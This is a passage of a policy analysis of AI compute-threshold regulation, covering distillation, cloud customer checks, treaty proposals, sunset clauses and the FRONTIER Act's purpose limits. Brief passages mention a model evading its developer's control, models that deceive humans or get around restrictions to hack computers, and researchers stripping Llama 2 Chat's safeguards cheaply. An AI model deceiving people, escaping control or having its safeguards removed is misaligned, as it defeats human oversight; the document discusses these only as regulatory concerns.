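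New York goes further by including a "group of persons acting in concert" in its definition of a person. This could cover several companies that share a training run, and perhaps also volunteers who train an open model together. The law doesn't specify which member of the group has to publish the reports. The EU guidelines are more helpful because they usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the responsible party.

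### Distilled models

The first RAISE Act included a rule meant to cover small models that copy the abilities of large ones. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model made by distilling a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. At the computing price used here, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the main threshold.

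The broad definition of distillation included any supervised training that used a larger model's output to produce a smaller model with "similar or equivalent" capabilities. A developer would have had to compare the two models' capabilities, and might not have known how much of its training data came from the larger model.

But the clause would have affected few small firms, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on one distilled model would have had no duties under the act, even though the model counted as a frontier model. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models of companies that were already regulated.

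Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause and the cost test. This simplified the law, but a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if it passes 10^26 operations on its own. Maldonado points out that distillation and similar techniques can preserve much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model either, though it counts the compute used to generate private training data from that model.

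The original clause was better targeted, for a law aimed at large companies, than its wide definition suggests. Legislators could restore it for models that a large developer distils from its own frontier models. Such a developer knows where its training data came from, so the law would not have to cover outsiders who trained on AI-generated text.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

A government can enforce a compute rule more easily if cloud companies know who rents their chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to make providers of advanced AI computing verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Other researchers propose that providers also keep records and help with enforcement.

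These checks extend a compute rule to cloud companies, which may train no models themselves, and to their customers. The number of customers affected depends on how much computing triggers a check. A provider would not need to look at anyone renting less than 1% of the computing for a 10^26 run, which is about 690,000 chip-hours and would cost $1.4 million. If legislators worried about customers who spread their work among several providers, they could lower that amount or have the providers share records, but either choice would affect more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

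In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer who opened an account, even if the customer only hosted a website. A separate duty to report customers would have applied only to those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

Checks on people who only use AI models would be broader still. Ansari notes that training customers are usually large and easy to identify, while requests to run a model are small, frequent and often automated. Monitoring individual requests would also reveal much more about what people do. Limiting checks to very large buyers, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, would avoid this. The law would still have to limit how long providers keep identity records.

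### How far treaty proposals would go

The widest compute rules appear in proposals for international treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four, by Aguirre and by teams led by Al Ramiah, Miotti and Scher, would all prohibit training above a certain level, and three of them would also license or monitor smaller runs.

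| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 operations, or 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 operations, or 10^19 per second | 10^25 operations, or 10^17 per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations, or 10^20 per second | 10^25 operations, or 10^18 per second |

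The lowest figure, 10^22 operations, is a ten-thousandth of the American threshold, and that much computing would cost about $14,000. Scher and colleagues would monitor training at that level without prohibiting it. But they would prohibit post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, above a certain limit, and the start-up in the earlier example would be right at that limit.

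These thresholds are so low because the treaties have a different purpose from American laws, which mostly require known companies to report what they are doing. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence prematurely. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that such a treaty has to control every place with enough computing power to break it, so its threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Better chips also let people fit the same amount of computing power into smaller facilities, and methods for training over slow connections let them spread it across scattered ones.

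At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations per second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. A group with fewer chips could hardly break the main limit, unless algorithms improved so much that the limit had to be lowered.

Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, which a university department or small company might own, so finding every such setup would be very hard. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect unconcealed sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but a site with 100 fits in a shipping container and looks unremarkable from outside. A government enforcing the 16-chip limit would therefore have to track chips from the factory and know who owned nearly all of them.

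The authors analyse only whether enforcement is technically possible and leave out legal and commercial obstacles. Their argument is sound if a small group could cause a global catastrophe with that much computing. Otherwise, a threshold this low would bring thousands of harmless organisations under surveillance for little benefit. Trying to stop every form of evasion also carries a risk, because each improvement in algorithms would give legislators a reason to widen the law again.

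### The law against splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and customers could avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. Drug traffickers did this to hide their earnings, sometimes by sending many people to different banks. Congress made the practice, known as structuring, a crime in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. A customer who splits deposits to avoid the report breaks the law even if the money was earned legally and taxed.

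At first the law seemed to have a strong intent requirement. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had bought cheques for just under $10,000 each from several banks to pay a casino debt. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that a customer meant to avoid the report.

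The government could also use civil forfeiture, which lets it take property connected to a crime without convicting or even charging the owner. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that has represented several owners, counted more than 2,500 structuring cases from 2005 to 2012 in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized a total of $242 million.

Some of the owners ran small businesses that handled a lot of cash. In 2013 the IRS seized more than $35,000 from Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer who kept deposits small because his insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash. The IRS also took about $447,000 from the Hirsch brothers, who supplied convenience stores on Long Island, and held it for more than two years without charging them. The government eventually returned the money in both cases.

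In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring, except in unusual circumstances. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration then examined a sample of earlier cases and reported in March 2017 that the money had come from legal sources in 91% of 278 cases. Agents had usually interviewed the owners only after taking their money, and often failed to look into reasonable explanations. The inspector general also found that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", cases that officials could settle faster than investigations of drug trafficking or money laundering.

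In the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, Congress wrote limits on the IRS into law. The agency may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to conceal another crime. The IRS must also make a good-faith effort within 30 days to notify the owners, who can ask for a prompt court hearing. Structuring is still a crime, and these limits apply only to the IRS.

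The reform took 33 years, even though the law had always required an intention to avoid the report. That requirement gave business owners little protection because agents could infer the intention from a pattern of deposits and seize the money before hearing any explanation. An AI regulator might make a similar mistake with a developer that trained a model using 9.5 × 10^25 operations. The developer might have run out of money or reached the performance it needed, and even if it wanted to avoid the law, a threshold is supposed to let developers stay below it.

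### Closing gaps without catching bystanders

The simplest way to protect start-ups is for the FRONTIER Act to treat someone who modifies an existing model as its developer only if the modification uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations, as SB 1047 did. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this fixed minimum would not exempt larger modifications as the original models grew. Congress could leave out SB 1047's cost test, because that test would gradually weaken the rule as computing became cheaper.

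A minimum contribution creates a new gap, because several companies could avoid the law by dividing one large run among themselves. The law could close this gap by adding together the compute of affiliates and of anyone who trained the model under a common plan. Two partners who agreed to split a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would both be covered, but a start-up that downloaded a published model would not, because it had no agreement with the original developer.

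If a regulator accuses partners of dividing work to stay below a compute threshold, the government should have to show that they did so mainly to avoid the law, using evidence such as contracts or internal messages. A compute total just below the threshold should not be enough. This intent requirement would make some evasion harder to punish, but the regulator could still require the partners' records. Except in emergencies, it should also have to hear their explanation before imposing a penalty.

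Safe harbours can protect firms that make honest mistakes. A start-up should be able to rely on the compute figure the original developer published, or on an official method of estimating it, unless it knows the figure is wrong. The FRONTIER Act already excuses reasonable, good-faith statements in a developer's report, but that doesn't help a start-up that wrongly concluded it had no report to publish. Cloud companies could have similar protection if they carried out the required checks but a customer lied to them.

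None of these clauses would cover someone who removes a model's safeguards using very little compute, as researchers did to Llama 2 Chat for $200. If the minimum contribution were low enough to include that person, the law would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes an open model. A separate rule could prohibit deliberately removing safeguards to help someone cause serious harm, however much compute it takes.

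## Sunset clauses and mandatory reauthorization

Each clause that closes a loophole widens a compute rule slightly, and legislators seldom narrow it later. A sunset clause gives them a deadline for doing so by ending the law, or some power in it, on a set date unless they vote to keep it. The US Congress used such a deadline to limit a surveillance programme in 2015, but it has also renewed powers with little change and let a widely supported law lapse during disputes over other issues.

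### How an expiry date changes the vote

To end an ordinary federal law, its opponents have to get a repeal through both chambers of Congress. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate, so 41 senators can block the repeal. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters need the 60 votes to renew it, and 41 opponents can let it expire.

Drafters can attach an expiry date to a whole law or to a single order.

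| What expires | Example | Time limit | Who can renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole law | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Ten years at first | Congress |
| One power | Section 702 surveillance | Two to six years | Congress |
| A ban on state laws | Great American AI Act draft | Three years | Congress |
| A single order | FRONTIER Act emergency order | 45 or 90 days | Secretary of Commerce |
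| A power to change the rule | European Commission's power over the AI Act's compute threshold | Five years | Renews itself unless Parliament or the Council objects |

The European example works almost in reverse. Article 97 of the AI Act gives the Commission its power over the threshold for five years from August 2024, then automatically extends it for another five unless someone objects in time.

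A sunset also needs a transition clause that settles what happens to orders and investigations already under way. This clause can matter as much as the sunset date, because a generous one lets officials continue that work for months after the law expires.

### Time limits in the AI bills

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from regulating AI development. The ban would have ended three years after enactment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Roll Call reported that the draft also set a three-year limit on the legal powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that evaluates AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the same limit applied to the draft's transparency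 and audit duties.

Cato's main worry was that the government would license auditors and hire technical experts, then might have to dismantle the whole system because Congress was busy or divided. Audits would start a year after enactment and take place every six months, so each large developer would go through only four or five before the law expired. If Congress began work on a renewal a year early, it would have two or three rounds of audits to learn from.

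Expiry would not necessarily free a small company from regulation either. The federal duties and the ban on state laws would end together, so the state laws that the ban had blocked would probably become enforceable again, and a start-up could go from one federal rule to several state ones. But if the duties expired and the ban remained, the largest developers might have no such duties at all, which is a good reason to give both the same expiry date.

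A three-year limit did not satisfy the draft's critics. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the ban on state laws a "generational mistake".

The summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists a time limit for every emergency order, but none for the developers' duties or the ban on new state obligations. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order can suspend or restrict it for 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding, and must lift it early if the risk passes or the developer meets the order's stated conditions.

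To keep a model suspended for a full year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, assuming each renewal also lasted 90 days:

45 + (4 × 90) = 405 days

The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of each order. These checks matter because the official who imposed the order also decides whether to renew it, and the summary mentions no limit on how many times it can be renewed.

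In the summer of 2026, an export-control directive barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic found the directive so complex that it suspended access for all customers, according to the Cato Institute. The models stayed offline for nineteen days, less than half the length of one provisional order. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, might still be able to use export controls and avoid the 90-day limit.

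### The theory of temporary laws

Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar, made the best-known case for sunsets in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators facing a new and poorly understood risk can pass a law for a few years, observe its effects, and decide again with better information. A temporary law can also win over colleagues who would refuse a permanent one. It also moves some power from the executive to the legislature, because an agency that needs a renewal has to explain how it has used its authority.

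A simple example makes the informational argument clearer. Suppose a rule has an even chance of doing one unit of good every year or one unit of harm, and legislators care about the next ten years. A permanent law then has an expected value of zero. If they pass it for three years instead, the first three years are still worth zero on average, and the other seven depend on the renewal:

expected value = 3.5 × (g − b)

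Here g is the chance that they renew the rule if it has done good, and b is the chance if it has done harm. With perfect judgement, g is 1, b is 0 and the sunset is worth 3.5 units. If they always renew, g and b are both 1 and the sunset is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if renewal depends on an unrelated dispute, since that makes g and b equal. Sunsets work only if the evidence influences which laws expire, so a high rate of expiry doesn't show that they work.

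Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) is more sceptical of temporary laws, partly because every renewal gives politicians another chance to seek money from the groups the law affects. Large AI companies can afford to lobby at each renewal, while a start-up might struggle to do it once.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress added some safeguards, including audits by the Justice Department's inspector general, so the deadline had some effect. But it also made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent.

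The two remaining provisions covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records under section 215. Congress extended them several times without significant change, the last time in 2011, for four years. By then the government was using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public didn't know this, and neither did many of the House members who voted.

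Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme in June 2013. Two years later, the provisions were due to expire again. A federal appeals court had just ruled that section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records, and supporters of an unchanged extension could not get enough votes. The provisions lapsed on June 1, 2015, and Congress restored them the next day in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection.

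This is the best evidence for Gersen's theory, although the crucial information came from a leak and had not emerged at the earlier deadlines. The sunset helped by making inaction unacceptable to the agencies, so they had to accept a reform to get their powers back.

The provisions expired again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, and House leaders dropped the final vote in May after President Trump threatened a veto. Congress never restored the provisions, though investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the deadline. The NSA had already stopped using the phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection, so the programme's defenders had less to lose from a lapse than in 2015.

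### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time. Agencies also obtain messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and critics want to require officials to get a warrant before searching for those messages.

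| Date | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | December 2012 | Original law |
| December 2012 | December 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | December 2023 | FBI needs a court order to view results in a narrow group of criminal cases |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | More limits on FBI searches; many more companies covered |

Congress also used short extensions to gain time in late 2017, late 2023 and the spring of 2026.

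The 2024 renewal is the clearest example of a sunset leading to a wider power. Until then the law had mainly covered phone, email and cloud companies. Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications. Supporters wanted to reach a type of company that the surveillance courts had ruled was outside the old definition, but the new wording could also cover a firm that only maintains an office's servers. Congress exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities, which suggests the definition would otherwise have covered them. The House rejected a warrant requirement on a 212 to 212 tie the same day it voted for this expansion.

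The expansion would have needed its own bill if section 702 had been permanent. Because section 702 was about to expire, Congress instead added the expansion to the reauthorization bill, which intelligence agencies were pressing it to pass within days. However, Congress also shortened the next term to two years, which brought the warrant dispute back sooner.

Congress failed to renew Section 702 in 2026. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed President Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reported that talks collapsed after Trump chose a housing official, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The House failed to pass a short extension on June 11 and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts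 surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day, its first lapse apart from a brief overrun of the deadline in 2024.

Collection continued despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the transition clause keeps existing authorizations in force until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a new one in March. Companies must still comply and have the same protection from lawsuits. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers seemed in no hurry to act.

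The effective deadline is therefore March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, officials would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law, Section 702 of FISA, before the newly elected Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants the warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to put the renewal into the yearly defence bill. Congress had not renewed the law by December 4, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

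### Export controls without a law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave the government its power to license exports of civilian technology with military uses. When Congress let the act expire in August 1994, President Clinton declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to keep the export rules in force. Apart from about nine months in 2000 and 2001, when Congress revived the old act, presidents relied on emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in August 2018.

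In the late 1990s, the export limits on fast computers rested mostly on emergency powers. Exporters needed the same licences as before, though the maximum fines were lower for years. Such an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents renewed it every year by issuing a short notice.

Expiry did not force a decision because the executive branch could use another power to nearly the same effect. Members of Congress who wanted looser or tighter controls could block each other's bills without ending the controls. In September 2001 the Senate passed a new export law by 85 votes to 14, but it stalled in the House.

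Two Republican Senate committee chairmen proposed a similar solution for section 702. A week before it expired, they urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2018 replacement export law has no general expiry date, so it would remain available if an AI law lapsed.

### The assault weapons ban

In 1994 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on making and selling magazines that held more than ten rounds and many semi-automatic rifles. People could keep and resell those made before the ban. The expiry date helped win support for the bill, whose first version had passed the House by only two votes.

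President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal of the federal assault weapons ban, but did little to secure one. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then voted it down, and the House never voted on a renewal. The ban expired that September, and Congress has not restored it.

Legislators did have new evidence by then. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, Christopher Koper and colleagues concluded that a renewed ban would probably have small effects on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably. They also warned that the ban had not yet had its full effect, because so many older magazines were still in circulation. Ten years was too short to test the law properly, and its supporters had lost control of Congress in that time. The evidence may have weakened their case,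 but party control of the House probably mattered more.

No other federal power could replace the ban, so this expiry had consequences. It also shows a risk for AI safety rules. If a rule prevents rare disasters, legislators could find it hard to tell whether three years without a disaster mean that the rule is working or that it was never needed.

### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they warn the government or one another about cyberattacks. It expired on September 30, 2025, as government funding ran out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025).

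Congress revived the law on November 12, but only until January 30. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse, which then occurred. The next renewal, signed on February 3, 2026, ran to September 30 and applied retroactively to the first expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

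Few people in Congress wanted the law to end. A House committee voted unanimously to renew it to 2035. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Paul as saying the amendment had been ready for over two years. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November for a ten-year extension in the defence bill. Only the House version included one.

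The damage so far seems modest. The Congressional Research Service warned in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) that information exchange and the market for outside security services might collapse without the law. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. Companies may have carried on because they expected Congress to renew the law again, so a permanent expiry could do more damage.

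Even this renewal could expand the law. The Congressional Research Service said Congress could widen the law's definitions, including to cover new kinds of attack. It also raised the possibility of requiring companies to share information that they now share voluntarily. Some of these changes may be useful, and Daniel wants the law to mention distillation attacks on AI models. But a company that expected its duties to stay the same for another ten years could end up with new ones.

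### Sunset reviews in the states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. These laws set an expiry date for agencies and licensing boards and require a study beforehand. Legislators found the studies slow and often fruitless, and around a third of the states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney.

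Texas has one of the strongest sunset review systems. A commission with its own staff reviews most agencies about every twelve years, holds public hearings and drafts a bill for each agency. By its own count, it has abolished around 40 agencies since 1977 and merged roughly 50 others. Many of these agencies were small, but the bills also change how the surviving agencies work. The commission has an advantage over Congress because it completes a detailed study before every deadline.

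Occupational licences have been much harder to end. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Licensed workers have a strong interest in keeping newcomers out, and they turn up to defend the licence.

A sunset can also remove a rule that lawmakers later decide to restore. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983. Forty years later, investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose, and in 2024 the state voted to bring licences back. Licensing might not have prevented the crime, but the state had given up one of its few ways to check on the industry.

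In 2017, Texas Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a routine bill to extend the Texas Medical Board and several other agencies. He wanted to force a special session on two unrelated issues, property taxes and which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature met that summer and renewed the agencies.

### Why some deadlines had an effect

The 2015 deadline led to reform because the public knew how officials had used the power, members of both parties objected, and the agencies still wanted to keep it. They had won easy renewals when the programme was secret. An AI sunset would need similar public information, either from published audits or from an evaluation due about a year before the vote. Without that information, legislators would probably rely on the regulator's account and on whichever companies lobbied hardest.

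A sunset clause also has to end the powers it covers when it expires. Export controls stayed in force for decades without their own law, and section 702 has continued for months under its transition clause. For a compute rule, legislators could let investigations of past violations continue but stop new reporting duties on the expiry date. They could also bar officials from imposing the same duties under emergency or export-control powers. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause does this only for emergency restrictions.

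Unrelated bargaining is harder to prevent. A legislature can promise a separate vote on renewal, but a later legislature can change the procedure, and leaders like to put expiring laws into must-pass bills. Tying the federal duties to the ban on state laws may help a little. AI companies would risk losing the ban and safety groups the duties, so both would have a reason to negotiate again. But each side could also demand more in exchange for its support, and the renewed law might cover more firms as a result.

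A three-year sunset would let Congress correct the compute threshold before many start-ups could afford a run of 10^26 operations. Based on the earlier estimate, such a run would still cost about $31 million by then. Congress could also lower the threshold, which would help if smaller models became dangerous, but start-ups could rely on the existing threshold for no more than three years.

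## Limits on the purpose of compute rules and the data they collect

Even if a law expires after three years, officials can extend it to new purposes before then. Legislators can guard against this by defining the harm they want to prevent and tying each power to that definition. They also have to limit how officials use the data they collect, because a regulator can reuse a report years later.

### How the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe

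The FRONTIER Act's main purpose limit is its definition of catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
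- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some invented cases show how much this leaves out.

| Event | Does it meet the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a novice release a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes | Help with a weapon, and more than 50 deaths |
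| A model unfairly rejects a million job applicants | No | Not a listed kind of conduct |
| An unsupervised model commits 2,000 frauds of $1 million each | Probably not | No single fraud is large enough |
| A model's cyberattack does $200 million of damage, and the victim's shares lose $5 billion | No | Lost share value doesn't count as property damage |
| The US military lawfully uses a model in an attack that kills 100 people | No | The bill excludes lawful federal activity |

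The fraud case is uncertain because the bill doesn't define "incident", and a regulator could argue that one model's 2,000 frauds were a single incident.

The bill also excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form, unless the other source is a foundation model, a broad category that includes chatbots. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

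An official would have trouble using this definition to regulate discrimination, copyright or political speech, but it gives less protection against premature orders. Before issuing a final emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists today even if the harm is years away. A court would probably give some weight to the word "imminent", but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be close.

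The reporting duties extend beyond the definition. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control of the model, even if no one was in danger. That is reasonable for an early-warning system, but it means the definition limits the government's emergency powers more tightly than its data collection.

### The exclusive-means clause

A definition is of little use if officials can restrict the same model under another law. Section 8(l) of the bill therefore makes emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit applies even if that risk is only a substantial part of the official's reasons. No other law can authorize such a restriction unless it expressly refers to the section, and a developer can sue to block a restriction that violates it.

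If an official gave a reason other than the real one, the developer would have to prove the real one, and a careful official might leave little evidence of it.

The clause also seems to leave other powers available when a catastrophic risk is not imminent, so an official with a weaker case for acting could have more ways to act. It protects only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so officials could still use other laws against a start-up's smaller model. But if the clause were extended to smaller models, no federal official could stop one that was about to cause a catastrophe, because the Secretary can't issue emergency orders for them.

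### The broader triggers in the superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply much more widely. It would permanently ban any AI system that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only matched human performance.

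The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

The broadest trigger in the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar is a list of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or improve the design of nuclear, chemical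 or biological weapons. Criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

Reason objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors' own press release said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. This is a convincing reading of the text. If the traits apply regardless of how much compute a model was trained with, they could also cover a small firm or someone who had downloaded a capable open model.

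The sponsors could reply that the bill is meant to stop current frontier development. Sanders told reporters it was irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their leaders acknowledge they are losing control, and warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

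Some people who want stricter AI rules oppose the proposed Sanders-Casar ban on artificial superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and was open to a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), written before the sponsors released the bill's text, he argued that a permanent ban by the United States alone went too far.

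Even someone who shares the sponsors' fears should want a tighter list. An ordinary coding assistant speeds up AI research a little, and the bill doesn't specify how much acceleration counts as "greatly". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help with research, and that speedup might or might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act also requires officials to make predictions, but it specifies the kind and size of harm they must predict.

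Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a bill could be much narrower, but the current one mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. On December 1, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Casar and Sanders were still promoting the full ban.

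### What registries and incident reports contain

The FRONTIER Act would mostly require data about companies. A large frontier developer would have to register its names, offices and three contact people. A privately held developer would also have to list everyone who owned at least 5% of it, or had done so in the previous five years. The government would publish a list of registered developers without the contact details. The bill doesn't make clear whether that list would name the owners.

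Developers would have to report the date of an incident, why it was serious and whether it involved their internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could also require "any additional information" by regulation. This clause is open-ended and could let the government demand chat records, for example, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow. The bill also doesn't require developers to remove users' names from incident reports.

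Within the Commerce Department, only staff with a specific need to know could read the reports. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive copies, and the need-to-know rule doesn't clearly apply to their offices. The bill exempts licensed verifiers' material from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, but not incident reports. To withhold those reports, the department would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, and state offices would have to rely on their own states' laws.

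California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act have clearer rules.

| | FRONTIER Act | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see confidential reports | Federal staff with a need to know; state attorneys general who opt in | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general, who may send incident reports to other state bodies or the federal government | Authorities that apply the Act; some foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
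| Public-records requests | Only verification material is expressly exempt | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employees' reports are exempt | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| When the government must delete data | No date | No date | When it no longer needs them for the original purpose |

Article 78 is the only one of the three that includes data minimization. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers under the Act. Its weakness is that the officials who hold the data also decide whether they still need them.

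The FRONTIER Act requires developers to keep redacted information for at least five years, and audit reports for as long as they have a frontier model deployed plus five years. These minimums help investigators, but the bill doesn't limit how long the government can keep its own copies. It also doesn't forbid other uses of the reports, such as in tax or immigration cases. Congress could add a purpose limit and a deletion date without removing any reporting duties.

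### What cloud companies know about their customers

Cloud companies already record much of what a regulator would need. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), their billing and service records show which chips a customer used, for how many hours, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. Identity checks would add the customer's owners, key personnel and stated purpose.

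Biden's executive order set a high threshold for reporting large computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second and a network speed of more than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100 chips running at their full rated speed to reach 10^20 operations per second.

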